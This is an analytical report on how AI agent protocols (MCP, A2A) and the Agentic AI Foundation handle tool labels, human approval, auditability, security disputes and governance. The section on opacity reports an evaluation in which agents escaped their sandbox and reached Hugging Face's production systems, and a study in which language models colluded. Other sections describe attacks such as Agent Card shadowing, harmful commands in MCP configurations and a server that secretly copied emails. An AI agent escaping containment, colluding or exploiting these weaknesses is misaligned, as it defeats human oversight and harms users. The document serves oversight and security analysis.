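Some large AI companies have made the optional labels compulsory for developers who want to reach their users. Anthropic requires servers in its directory for Claude to label their tools, and says missing labels are the most common reason for rejection, accounting for 30% of cases. Developers must also put reading and writing into separate tools. According to Anthropic's review criteria, read-only tools can run in Claude without the user confirming each call, while destructive tools always require confirmation. Claude Code also uses the read-only label to save time, by running several read-only tools at once. The directory doesn't accept tools that transfer money, a risk for which MCP has no label.

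OpenAI's reference requires three of the four labels for ChatGPT apps and makes `idempotentHint` optional. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, which covers servers that developers connect themselves, follows the cautious default by treating a tool without the read-only label as a write action, which needs confirmation unless the user changes the settings. Visual Studio Code usually asks for confirmation before running a tool, but not if the tool is labelled read-only. About 17% of users of GitHub's own server turn on a mode that offers only read-only tools.

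Most other applications make little use of the labels. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of 41 open-source hosts (25 applications and 16 SDKs for building agents) to see how each handles an ordinary MCP tool call by default. In 39 of them, labelling a tool as destructive changed nothing. Some of these 39 prompt the user for approval of ordinary calls anyway, but most never do. The two exceptions are OpenAI's Codex CLI, which uses the labels to decide whether to prompt, and Qwen Code, which has a language model judge each call.

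Yao and colleagues paired 269 destructive tools from MCP's official registry with each of the 25 applications to estimate what would happen if hosts honoured the cautious defaults. In 60.7% of the pairs, weighted to represent the registry, the tool would run with no enforced human approval. That share would fall to 5.4% if every application required human approval for any tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive. The remaining cases are destructive tools mislabelled as safe.

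Users would be asked for approval far more often. Among tools that a search program had flagged as possibly destructive but that proved harmless, the share of pairs in which the user is asked would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Most of these tools have no label that would exempt them. The sample is also limited to open-source hosts. When the researchers added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, based on their documentation, the share without approval under current defaults fell from 60.7% to 47.5%.

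Dumbris describes a vicious circle in which developers don't label their tools because most clients ignore labels, and clients ignore them because most tools have none. The directories' rules can break this circle, but only for servers that want a listing. The MCP project was slow to set an example. Its demonstration server had labels on only one of its 18 tools until May 2026, when the project accepted a change that labelled the rest (olaservo (2026), in *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*).

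### A small vocabulary or a rich one

This record is a good reason to keep the vocabulary small. Developers who leave four labels blank are unlikely to fill in ten, and companies that disagree about `openWorldHint` would probably disagree about "sensitive" too. More labels from untrusted servers would also give dishonest developers more ways to make a tool look safe. A tool's risk depends on what else the agent can use, which no label on a single tool can describe. Developers who build autonomous agents have another reason to oppose new labels, because they think asking for confirmation slows agents down and rely on sandboxes instead.

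Business customers tend to want more labels than MCP has. A hospital may need to know that a tool returns patient records before it allows an agent to use email in the same session, and MCP's four current labels cannot express this, even in combination. The shortage also leads companies to create their own labels. In its *Interface* for tool labels, Databricks now prefers a single `effect` label with values such as "write", "update" and "destructive", and keeps the older flags partly for compatibility with MCP. According to Block's *Scripted Tools* (2026), developers at Block tried to add their own fields to MCP's labels for the Trailblaze project, but the SDKs dropped or rejected them. They used `_meta` instead. That works when one organisation controls both the server and the client, but other companies' clients will not recognise the field.

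The strongest candidate for a fifth label is probably one for tools that send data out. It would give a client a definite action to take, asking before a call that could send out private data the agent has already read. It would also separate two risks that `openWorldHint` now combines. A label for spending money would satisfy the maintainers' first question just as easily.

Some hosts are starting to rely less on labels. VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes an optional setting in which a language model assesses each tool call and the user has to confirm only those it does not approve. The model can take the call's inputs into account and doesn't need the developer to have filled in a label, although the documentation warns that it can make mistakes. The setting also lets one company decide, within its own product, which risks matter, whereas anyone can read MCP's four definitions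 and propose a change to them.

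## A2A's principle that agents need not reveal how they work

MCP has labels for what a tool might do, but A2A's designers deliberately left out an equivalent for the tools behind a remote agent. The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "opaque execution" among its guiding principles. Agents work together using the capabilities they declare and the messages they exchange, without having to reveal their "internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations".

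The principle appears in the introduction to the A2A specification and contains none of the capitalised key words. It doesn't stop a company from explaining how its agent works, but no other provision requires it to. A company can therefore disclose nothing about its agent's workings and still comply fully with A2A, whereas an application that never asks before a tool call departs from an MCP recommendation.

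### What the other side receives

A client first gets the Agent Card, which must give the agent's name, description, version and address, the data formats it accepts, its optional features and its skills. A skill is a short text with a name and tags, such as "flight booking". Naming the company behind the agent is optional. The card has no field for the language model, the tools, the other agents that may take part or how long anyone keeps the data. An agent can offer a fuller card to clients that log in, but its operator chooses what to add.

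Ghumare describes an attack called shadowing, in which someone copies a trusted card and changes only the address, which can send a client to the wrong place. A digital signature protects against this. The company converts the card to a standard form, so that the same content always produces the same text, and signs that text with a private key. The client repeats the conversion and checks the signature with the company's public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered the address. However, signing is optional, and verifying a signature before trusting a card is recommended (SHOULD) but not required. Ghumare also points out that a valid signature does not show that the organisation holding the key deserves trust. A company can also sign a misleading description of its own agent.

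The client can follow the task's state, but "working" may mean a single database lookup or an hour of calls to ten other agents. Two states pause the task. In `TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED`, the agent needs more information. In `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`, it needs a credential or permission, and the specification's examples include human approval before a destructive action. The agent MUST then send a message explaining what authorisation it needs, unless the two sides have settled the details another way. If the client is itself an agent working for someone else, it can pause its own task in the same state and pass the request up the chain until it reaches a person.

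The client receives messages with questions and progress notes as well as the finished artifacts. The remote agent decides which messages to save in the task's history. Clients MUST NOT rely on the history to include every important message unless they have separately agreed on this. A client that loses its connection may permanently miss some status messages.

### Booking a flight through two agents

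Suppose a traveller asks a travel company's AI agent for a cheap flight to New York. The company's agent reads the airline's Agent Card, finds a booking skill and sends the airline's agent the message "Book me a flight", the example used in the specification. The airline's agent pauses the task and asks for the departure and arrival cities. The company's agent replies with San Francisco and New York.

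The airline's agent then searches a fare database, calls another company's pricing agent and settles on a fare of $420. The travel agent receives no information about these steps. Before charging the traveller's card, the airline's agent pauses the task again, this time to request authorisation for the $420 charge. The travel agent passes the request to the traveller, who approves it, and the airline's agent returns the ticket as an artifact.

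The traveller now has a ticket, knows its price and remembers approving it. She cannot learn from the exchange whether a $350 seat was available, whether her past bookings affected the fare or which companies received her name. A client may also resolve an approval request itself or pass it to another agent, so a travel company that lets its agent approve anything under $500 could have paid without asking her.

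The travel agent has somewhat more information, including the task's identifier, its timestamps and the wording of each message. It can also compare the fare with other airlines' fares. But it cannot check what the airline's agent did with the request, and the request itself was vague. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from an open project that builds identity software for agents, explains that an MCP request names the tool it calls, while an A2A request has no field for the operation, so the remote agent has to infer it from free text. A program that screens requests between the two companies therefore cannot allow searches and block purchases by checking a name. AGNTCY has an interest in pointing out gaps its own software might fill, but the specification's list of fields supports the point.

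It is also unclear whether the approval would cover a $30 seat fee that the airline's agent adds an hour later. A2A's working draft, which AGNTCY quotes, leaves the scope, duration and withdrawal of an approval to the agent's developer, the issuer of the credential or an extension. But an agent MUST NOT treat the pause itself as permission, and it cannot assume that an approval extends to later messages in the same task unless one of those parties has provided for that. On this reading, the airline's agent should ask again about the seat fee, though the airline can define its approvals more broadly.

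An auditor who investigates a complaint six months later may find less information than the travel agent had. The airline's agent may have deleted the task. If it hasn't, the auditor can retrieve the task's final state, the ticket and whatever messages the agent saved. The approval may be missing, because agents normally receive credentials outside A2A so that intermediaries cannot read them. That is good security, but the travel agent may not know when the airline's agent received permission and resumed work.

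The specification recommends audit trails for sensitive operations without defining what they should contain. It also forbids personal data in logs unless that data is necessary and properly protected, which protects travellers' privacy but could remove details the auditor needs. To find out why the fare was $420, the auditor would have to ask the airline and then the pricing company, and both would need to have kept records. Ghumare notes that developers complain about a similar problem, since one request can pass through several layers of software that are monitored separately. A2A's task identifiers help to match up the records if the companies log them.

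### Why the designers chose opacity

The A2A Project gives security and intellectual property as its reasons for this principle. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* adds data privacy. Salesforce, which helped found the project at the Linux Foundation, describes the benefit as collaboration without exposing "proprietary reasoning models or internal architecture".

The trade-secret argument is easy to understand in the airline's case. Its pricing method is very valuable to competitors, so it would be unlikely to join a protocol that revealed the method to every travel company that asked for a fare. The security argument is also sound, within limits. A list of an agent's tools and instructions would help an attacker plan, and the agent's memory may contain other customers' data.

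Opacity also makes it easier for companies to work together. Developers build agents with different frameworks, which may have no common definition of a plan or a memory. If agents had to share their plans, the protocol's designers would first need to define a standard format for them, then revise it as the technology changed. Without that requirement, a simple program and an agent that coordinates fifty others can use the same protocol.

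Businesses have long dealt with each other without revealing how they work internally. A human travel agent who phoned an airline didn't learn how it set its fares. But the airline could later ask the employee who took the call about a strange booking. A language model retains nothing of the booking beyond what the company stored, so what the company chooses to log matters more than it did for a phone call.

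### What opacity costs

This principle weakens oversight because a client can't distinguish a task done properly from one done by unacceptable means. AGNTCY describes an OpenAI evaluation in which agents had the legitimate goal of solving a security benchmark. They exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape their sandbox, then reached the production systems of the AI company Hugging Face while looking for anything that would help. AGNTCY uses the case to argue for narrower permissions, and it was a test rather than a job delegated over A2A. But if a remote agent did something similar during a delegated task, its client could receive the statuses "working" and then "completed", as it would for any other job.

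Liability becomes harder to establish because the companies that may be at fault hold the evidence. If the traveller is charged for two tickets, the error could lie with the travel agent's message, the airline's agent or a payment service that neither she nor the travel company has heard of. A court could order the companies to hand over their records, but A2A only recommends keeping records, so there may be none. The travel company can protect itself with a contract that requires the airline to keep logs, but the traveller isn't a party to that contract.

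Collusion may be the hardest problem to detect. Two airlines' agents could agree on fares by exchanging messages, or could both rely on the same pricing agent. If the travel agent received two offers of $420, it could not tell whether the airlines were coordinating, because competition can also push prices together. Even a complete record of messages would miss agents that each kept prices high without communicating. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which governance mechanisms cut collusion among language models from 50% to 5.6%. The experiment suggests that models collude in some settings and that rules can reduce collusion, but it did not test whether access to an agent's workings would help an investigator.

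### Who gains from the default

The companies that operate remote agents gain most from this principle, because they decide what to disclose and to whom. According to Ghumare, the founding organisations were Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. Companies like these sell agents or the platforms that run them. A2A's steering committee, now part of the AAIF, could change the default, but the protocol's main backers have little commercial reason to want that. Small companies benefit too, because a start-up with a clever scheduling method can offer it to a much larger customer without revealing how it works.

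Opacity also gives users some protection. The traveller's own agent doesn't have to tell the airline that she would pay $600 if necessary. If both sides had to share their plans, the airline could charge her $600.

This is a good reason not to make agents disclose everything to each other, but a much weaker one for withholding information from an agent's own user, an auditor or a regulator. None of them is bargaining with the airline over the fare or competing with it. A bank keeps its fraud checks secret from customers but still has to show them to its supervisor. A2A's principle doesn't distinguish between these audiences. Large customers can demand records in their contracts, and regulators can use the law where they have jurisdiction, but an individual traveller has neither option.

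### Whether extensions change it

A2A lets anyone add features through extensions. An agent lists the extensions it supports in its Agent Card, each identified by a web address, and a client asks to use one by naming it in the request header. *A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025), Google's introduction to the mechanism, presents the Traceability extension as a way to follow what agents do.

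With this extension, an agent returns a log of the calls it made to tools and other agents. *A2A Traceability Extension*, MILO's unofficial guide to the sample code, lists fields for the type of call, its timing, its cost and any error. In the flight example, the travel agent would learn that the airline's agent had called a fare database, a pricing agent and a payment tool. If the pricing agent also supported Traceability, its own log could appear inside the airline's. Otherwise, the airline's log would show the call to the pricing agent but not the calls the pricing agent made.

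An auditor could use such a log to answer some questions, especially which companies took part. It would not show why the fare was $420, because it records only calls. The airline's developers also decide which steps to record, and the travel agent cannot tell whether they left any out.

Aion publishes another extension named "Traceability" that reveals even less. The client sends tracking identifiers with its request, but the remote agent should not return any trace data. The airline and its suppliers could use the identifiers to match their internal logs, but the travel agent would learn nothing new. An extension described in BeeAI's *Basic Usage* comes closer to revealing an agent's reasoning, since it lets an agent send notes on its planning and execution as it works. In the sample code, however, the developer wrote these notes in advance.

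The rules for extensions favour the remote agent, which can mark an extension as required and turn away clients that don't support it. If a client requests an extension that the agent doesn't support, the agent SHOULD normally ignore the request and carry on without the extension. The travel company can check the card beforehand and choose an airline that offers Traceability, but this is little help if only one airline flies the route.

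Extensions can also increase what users reveal. Secure Passport, one of four examples in the guide *Extensions in A2A*, gives the remote agent information about the user so it can personalise its service. The unofficial site A2A Protocol includes loyalty tier and preferred currency in this information. An airline could use these details to offer a better seat or to estimate how much the traveller is likely to pay.

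A successful extension can eventually become part of the core protocol, so Traceability could one day stop being optional. According to *A2A Protocol*, an unofficial overview of the protocol's security, a developer made a more ambitious proposal for a "values floor" for agents that included auditability and non-deception. The project had not adopted it by mid-2026. For now, extensions give companies a format for disclosing information if they want to, but don't require them to disclose anything.

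### Kang and Diponegoro's six governance functions

Kang and Diponegoro's June 2026 paper is the most systematic attempt to list what the protocols lack. It examines whether a group of agents could govern itself using only what a protocol provides. Suppose five agents have to decide whether a software design meets a company's compliance rules. They need to know who belongs to the group, argue about the evidence, vote, record any minority view, refer the matter to a person if they are too unsure, and leave a record that others can check.

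These six functions come from three bodies of work. The first is political and organisational theory, specifically Jürgen Habermas's account of reasoned debate and Robert's Rules of Order, a manual of parliamentary procedure. The ideas about membership and decision rules come from research on shared resources and multi-agent systems. The requirements for human oversight and audit come from standards and laws such as the EU AI Act.

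They then read the specifications of five protocols: MCP, A2A, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) for routing messages between agents, and ERC-8004, a draft standard for registering and rating agents on the Ethereum blockchain. A protocol received two points for each function its specification fully defined, one for each it partly covered and none for each it lacked, for a maximum of 12. Only features in the specification counted, not those developers could build on top of it.

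| Protocol | Membership | Deliberation | Voting | Preserved dissent | Human escalation | Audit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A2A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ACP | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| ANP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ERC-8004 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

None of the five protocols fully covers any function, and all five lack voting, preserved dissent and escalation to humans. A2A received its point because Agent Cards show which agents exist, although the protocol has no procedure for admitting an agent to a group or removing it. The paper concludes that governance is a missing layer above the existing protocols.

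The totals depend heavily on the choice of functions. Kang and Diponegoro argue that their six are necessary and sufficient for governance, but acknowledge that these come from Western organisational theory and that other traditions might yield different ones. TCP/IP would probably score zero on this test, and few people would call that a defect. A low score shows that functions are missing from the protocol, but not whether they belong there. A company that wants its agents to vote can write software for that and send the ballots over A2A.

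Four of the six functions also matter only when agents decide something together, and the traveller's booking involves no vote or minority opinion. Only human escalation and audit are relevant to her case, because she may not see a request for approval and it may be impossible to reconstruct what happened.

A2A's score of zero for human escalation looks too low. The paper defines the function as "conditions and mechanisms for routing decisions to human authority" and finds no such mechanism in A2A, but it doesn't discuss either of the states in which a task pauses. It could reasonably exclude the input-required state, as it excluded MCP's elicitation feature, because asking a user for information is different from referring a decision to someone with authority. The authorisation state is harder to exclude, because the specification gives human approval as one of its uses and describes how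 the request can move up a chain of agents.

A2A does not define when an agent must ask, and the request may ultimately reach another program instead of a person. A2A therefore can't receive full marks, but the paper's own scoring rule gives one point for covering part of a function. One could reply that the criterion means decisions by a group of agents, which is how the paper applies it to MCP, but the paper's definition doesn't include that limit.

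The audit scores are also hard to reconcile. MCP gets a point because its sessions keep track of a connection and its tool calls return structured results, even though it has no tamper-evident log. A2A has no such log either, but its tasks have identifiers, timestamps, a partial history and stored results. If MCP deserves a point for audit, A2A probably does too. With both changes, A2A would score three out of 12, which is still low but higher than the current scores of the other four.

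Some of the paper's background is out of date or wrong. It places A2A's transfer to the Linux Foundation in 2026 instead of June 2025, and treats ACP as a separate protocol ten months after ACP merged into A2A. It also finds that nobody had proposed a governance extension for A2A, but the A2A Project's *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026), an experimental extension for authorising actions during a task, dates from 14 May 2026. Whether this counts as a governance extension again depends on whether governance includes a single agent asking for permission.

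These problems don't affect the finding that the five protocols have no voting and don't preserve dissent. The finding on audit also holds in its main point, that none of them was designed to produce a tamper-evident record of how agents reached a decision. A2A could require such a record and still protect trade secrets, because an airline could give it to an auditor without showing it to competitors.

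## The 2026 dispute over who must make MCP safe

In April 2026 the security company OX Security publicly disputed with Anthropic how responsibility for safety is divided between the people who write MCP and the developers who build on it. The two groups have no contract with each other, so the division depends on MCP's own documents and on how its maintainers interpret them.

### What OX Security reported and proposed

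To start an MCP server on the user's computer, the host runs a command from a configuration file, then communicates with the server over a local connection that the specification calls stdio. The official SDKs pass the command to the operating system without checking that it starts an MCP server. If an outsider can influence the configuration, the host may run a harmful command.

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* attributes this to an "architectural design decision" in the SDKs, which every developer who uses them unknowingly inherits. The researchers ran commands on six live commercial platforms and got a malicious test entry into nine of the 11 MCP registries they tried. The figures in the title show how far the code has spread, but they are a poor guide to how many machines an attacker could reach. OX Security counted just over 7,000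 publicly accessible servers.

The company had also made more than 30 separate reports to projects built on MCP. Of the ten affected products it listed, three had released a fix. This slow, product-by-product repair was its main argument for a central one, which it said would protect every project at once. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a post on a security blog, lists four proposals:

- a client would start only servers that come with a manifest, a published description of the program, instead of running any command it finds
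- the SDKs would block high-risk programs by default
- developers would have to switch on a "dangerous mode" before building a command from changeable inputs
- marketplaces would require manifests signed by a developer whose identity they had verified

### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic declined to change the protocol. By OX Security's account, the company called the behaviour "expected", described this way of starting servers as a secure default, and said that checking the input was the developer's job. It did not object to publication. Bucknall and colleagues explain that this position follows from MCP's trust model, which assumes that a client's configuration is trustworthy, so the developer of the host application has to make sure that it is. An update to MCP's security policy then made this position clearer.

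Model Context Protocol's published policy summary applies similar reasoning to a related case, in which the client and a local server attack each other. It says that a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", and that the local connection "is not a sandbox". That is correct, because no message format can restrain a hostile program that is already running with the user's privileges. But OX Security was asking about the moment before the server starts, when the SDK could still check what it was about to run.

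Anthropic had some outside support. Hirschberg (2026), in *If "stdio" is a Vulnerability, So Is "git clone"*, accepted that the research was real and the affected products had bugs, but objected to blaming MCP's design, since programmers' tools such as Git, Docker and Jupyter have run commands from configuration files for years. He ranked six such mechanisms by how firmly they ask for permission and put MCP in the middle, because the applications he looked at ask the user to approve each server. He conceded, in OX Security's favor, that all these tools assume a person reviews the file before the program runs it, and that an AI agent can now edit the file itself. He would prefer tools to ask for approval again whenever an approved file changes. Hirschberg's company and OX Security both sell security products, and OX Security announced new protections for its customers in its report on MCP.

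The two sides had different products in mind. Anthropic's assumption is reasonable on a programmer's laptop, where the person who writes the configuration usually owns the machine. It fails when a company runs agents on its own computers and lets customers add servers through a web page. The company's developers then have to filter what customers enter. Anthropic holds that they should know this, but the ten products OX Security cited suggest that many did not.

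### Who has to take care

The answer to this dispute is a conduct rule, because the client and server exchange the same messages whoever does the checking. The answer affects only who must do the checking and who suffers if nobody does.

A check added by the protocol's authors to the official SDKs would reach most applications, since about four in five of those that Majeed and colleagues examined use an official SDK. But it would reduce compatibility. Bucknall and colleagues note that accepting only manifests would have stopped every existing local server from starting until its developer published one. OX Security's other proposals would have been less disruptive. A "dangerous mode" switch, for example, would affect only developers who build commands from changeable inputs. A list of blocked or permitted programs is weaker protection. One of the ten products already had such a list, and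 the researchers bypassed it.

The current rules give most of the work to application developers. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires clients that offer one-click installation to show a consent dialog. It only recommends that the client highlight dangerous commands and run the server in a sandbox with minimal privileges, although a sandbox would limit the damage even if the user made a mistake.

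The user makes the final decision about installing a server, often by looking at a line of code. A programmer may notice something odd in it, but someone who wants an assistant to sort their email probably won't. Approval at installation also offers little protection against changes in later versions. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that behaved properly for 15 versions before its developer added code that secretly copied messages to an outside address. MCP's official registry has put off scanning servers' source code until a later version.

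Some security specialists see the same shift in the July 2026 specification as a whole. According to SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026), the internet security company Akamai believes the revision removed several risks from the protocol but gave developers and platform operators more to secure. Kale, who had spent two years building agent systems on MCP, reached a similar conclusion in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (2026).

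### How the decision was made and who could appeal

Anthropic had contributed MCP to the AAIF four months earlier, but OX Security still took its proposals to Anthropic, which turned them down. Neither OX Security nor Bucknall and colleagues mention a SEP or a public vote on the question.

Under MCP's policy, researchers report vulnerabilities privately. The maintainers of the affected SDK assess the report and check whether other SDKs have the same problem. If the cause lies in the specification, they discuss it with its maintainers. Secrecy makes sense at this stage because publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. But once the maintainers decide that the behaviour is intentional, there is no fix to wait for, and they have in effect decided who must take precautions. Model Context Protocol (2025) promised that "meeting notes and decisions will always be public", but this referred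 to the meetings where maintainers review SEPs, so it may not cover a ruling on a private report.

OX Security could have written a SEP and looked for a sponsor. Under MCP's charter template, if a working group's leader closes a SEP, its author may appeal to the core maintainers. MCP's governance page also makes the core maintainers responsible for resolving disputes. The lead maintainers rank above them and can veto any decision, but are expected to explain their reasons publicly. According to MCP's *Contributor Ladder*, lead maintainers hold the role for life and can act alone.

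The policy summary mentions no appeal against a finding that a reported behaviour is intentional. The existing appeal routes end with MCP's own leaders, all of whom work for AAIF platinum members. These routes are designed for people who write proposals, so someone whose files were exposed by a badly configured application would have no obvious way to use them.

MCP now has a Security Interest Group that could discuss such an argument publicly. Anyone can join, and its charter covers how clients can verify the local programs they start and what should happen when a server changes after approval. The group also helps people who have filed private reports reach the right maintainer. It can vet a proposal and pass it on, but another group or the SEP process has to decide.

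### The login rules

The maintainers took a different approach to another security problem, how a server on the web identifies who is connecting. The first version of MCP had no rules on this, but the March 2025 version added a framework based on OAuth, the standard that lets an application use someone's account without learning the password. Bucknall and colleagues call the framework optional, while *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls OAuth mandatory for logins over the web. The two descriptions are compatible if logins were optional but any login had to use OAuth.

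OAuth requires the login service to identify the application requesting access. Developers normally register their applications by hand, which is impractical when any MCP client may connect to any of thousands of servers. MCP therefore recommended dynamic client registration, in which the client registers itself automatically. A server that doesn't properly check the information the client submits can grant access to the wrong party.

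Zhou and colleagues used two search engines for internet-connected devices to find 28,715 possible MCP servers, then sent each one an opening message and confirmed that 7,973 were live. Of these, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without logging in. Most of the no-login servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records.

Another 2,428 servers used OAuth, and 1,118 of those advertised automatic registration. After removing duplicates, broken servers and those behind company access controls, the researchers had 119 they could test. All 119 had at least one flaw, and 115 (96.6%) had a flaw in registration. In 72 cases the consent page did not show where the access would be sent, so even users who read it carefully could not make an informed decision.

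The 96.6% applies only to servers that offered automatic registration and were open enough to test, not to all MCP servers or even all those with OAuth. The researchers confirmed every flaw by hand, and nine of the flaws received entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Zhou and colleagues suspect that many developers implemented just enough of OAuth to make connections work and left out the checks. They want some of MCP's recommendations on those checks to become requirements.

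The maintainers had already begun to replace automatic registration when this study appeared in May 2026. Since November 2025, the specification's preferred method has been for the client's developer to publish a description of the client at a web address, where the server looks it up. Automatic registration remained as a fallback so that existing software would keep working. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) reports that the maintainers formally deprecated it in July 2026. That month's revision of the specification also requires clients to check which login service a response came from, if the response names one. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes this and five other changes as clarifications of established practice.

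According to Bucknall and colleagues, the argument for replacing automatic registration was that it placed too much responsibility on server developers, who often lacked the expertise to implement it correctly. The maintainers accepted this argument for logins and changed the protocol. OX Security had made much the same argument about starting local servers, but Anthropic answered in April 2026 that developers were responsible.

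Compatibility explains some of this difference. Old and new registration methods can work side by side, whereas a client that requires a manifest cannot start a server that lacks one. But the maintainers could have introduced manifests gradually too, first as an option, then as the preferred method and finally as a requirement. They have since adopted a policy of keeping deprecated features for at least 12 months, which is designed for such transitions. Disruption to existing servers is therefore a better argument against a sudden change than against any change.

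### Why security may cost more later

Bucknall and colleagues argue that adding security to a protocol takes more work as more people adopt it. If every local server needed a manifest that took an hour to write, 1,000 servers would require 1,000 hours of work, and 70,000 would require 70,000. Nobody can order developers to write the manifests, and they have little reason to start before clients demand them. A client that demands them too early loses most of its tools, so its maker prefers to wait as well.

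Their main historical example is HTTPS, the encrypted version of HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages. HTTP became a published standard in 1996 without encryption, so anyone on the route between a reader and a website could read or alter a page. Netscape was already developing an encryption method, and by 2000 HTTPS was a standard too. But for years websites used it mainly for financial transactions, where the payment card industry required it. In 2017 half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted HTTP by default.

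HTTPS worked, but a website needed a certificate that cost money and was hard to install, and the risks of an unencrypted site fell almost entirely on its visitors. Three changes made HTTPS common. Let's Encrypt offered free certificates that were easy to obtain, browsers began to warn people about unencrypted sites, and the US government required HTTPS on federal websites by the end of 2016. Bucknall and colleagues suggest equivalents for MCP, such as free tools that scan and certify servers, SDKs that warn users about uncertified servers, and large customers that insist on certification. These measures can only work once the MCP specification defines what a secure server is, and it does not do so for many important features.

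The authors say they show only that the conditions for a security deficit in MCP exist, not that it already has one. Zhou and colleagues add evidence of widespread flaws, but a single survey cannot show that the cost of fixing them is rising. Stanley, in *MCP security isn't inevitable*, cites an estimate by the security company BlueRock that about 36.7% of more than 7,000 servers may share one type of weakness, and accepts that the exact share could be disputed.

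The login case also complicates the argument for acting early. Automatic registration was an early security measure, added four months after MCP's launch, and the maintainers had to replace it. Replacing it would have been harder if they had made it compulsory for every server. Some problems have no reliable solution yet because they come from the language models, which can be misled by hidden instructions. A rule written now for these problems could make the wrong remedy hard to replace. That risk is a weaker reason to delay changes to how local servers are launched, because OX Security had proposed specific changes.

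### Whether concentrated authority helps

Bucknall and colleagues criticize how MCP is run but raise a possible counterargument, that a few people who control a protocol can put security first without waiting for thousands of contributors to agree. The history of MCP's login rules gives this some support. Within 16 months, the maintainers introduced one registration method, chose another as the preferred method and deprecated the first.

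But the HTTPS specification was finished by 2000, and the delay in adopting it came from websites. MCP's leaders can rewrite their specification quickly, but they cannot update other people's servers. Dhamsania warns that any server from the protocol's first year probably relies on assumptions the specification has since dropped. The makers of large applications may have more influence, as browser makers did with HTTPS. If Claude and ChatGPT stopped connecting to servers that used the old registration method, most developers who wanted to reach their users would upgrade.

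The same concentration of power makes it easy to refuse a change. Bucknall and colleagues point out that MCP's leaders could reject a security measure that conflicted with their employers' interests, though they do not accuse anyone of abusing this power. Companies whose own products start local servers would bear part of the burden of a stricter rule, and OX Security listed Anthropic's Claude Code among the affected applications. Anthropic may have judged the proposals purely on their merits, but users and developers have no good way to tell without a published account of how it weighed them.

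## The Agentic AI Foundation: who holds the votes and vetoes

The Agentic AI Foundation's board handles money, membership and the admission of new projects, while each project controls its own specification. The foundation therefore does not decide questions like the one OX Security raised. Anyone who wants to change a conduct rule in MCP or A2A has to persuade the people who run that protocol.

### What moved in December 2025

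Following Anthropic's donation, MCP's governance rules make the project a series of LF Projects, LLC, meaning a separate compartment within a company that holds Linux Foundation projects. The company's policies, including those on trademarks, apply to everyone who takes part in MCP, and the company must approve any change to the governance rules.

MCP contributors still own the copyright in what they write and license it to everyone else, normally under the Apache License 2.0. This licence lets anyone, including Anthropic's competitors, use, change and republish the specification.

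"For MCP little changes", the Model Context Protocol project told its users when it announced the donation. The same maintainers would keep running the protocol by the same procedure. The foundation's board would decide on budgets, investments, recruitment and new projects, but the projects would keep "full autonomy" over their technical direction.

This separation stops companies from buying changes to a protocol through their membership fees. A bank that pays $200,000 to join the foundation gets no vote on the wording of MCP's refusal rule. The drawback is that the separation also keeps the foundation's wider membership, which is much more varied than the group that writes MCP, from shaping the conduct rules.

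### Fees and seats

The Agentic AI Foundation has four membership tiers. The dues below come from its price list and apply to organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation. Other companies pay $5,000 to $20,000 more.

| Tier | Dues | Members in October 2026 | Board seats | Technical committee seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Gold | $200,000 | About 50 | 1, shared | None |
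| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on number of employees | About 247, including associates | None | None |
| Associate | Free for approved non-profit, academic and government bodies | Counted with silver | None | None |

The platinum members are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. These eight companies have been the platinum members since the launch, and the charter caps the tier at eight. The price list marks the tier as "Not Available", so a company that joins later cannot buy a seat of its own. Bucknall and colleagues found no such cap in the two other Linux Foundation bodies they compared with the AAIF.

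The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) had 305 members on 22 October. The eight platinum members, 2.6% of the total, are entitled to eight of the nine board seats.

The Stack reported 18 gold members at the launch, and the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced another 18 in February. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) lists four more in May, and its *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026) lists three in August. The seven who joined in October bring the total to 50, provided that none left or changed tier. At the listed rates, the gold members would pay $10 million in dues and the platinum members $2.8 million, so the gold members would contribute more than three times as much money for an eighth as many seats.

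About four in five members have no representative on the board, including many of the organisations that might speak for the public. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, joined as an associate in August. Mozilla and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, followed in October. Associates can propose working groups and take part in technical collaborations, but they have no voting rights. The Gates Foundation joined as a gold member, so it helps elect one representative, along with several banks and technology companies.

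The Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* lists eight people, none from Block, although Block is entitled to a seat. A representative of AWS chairs the board, and one from Google is treasurer. Zhong Wu of the online shopping company Shopify represents the gold members.

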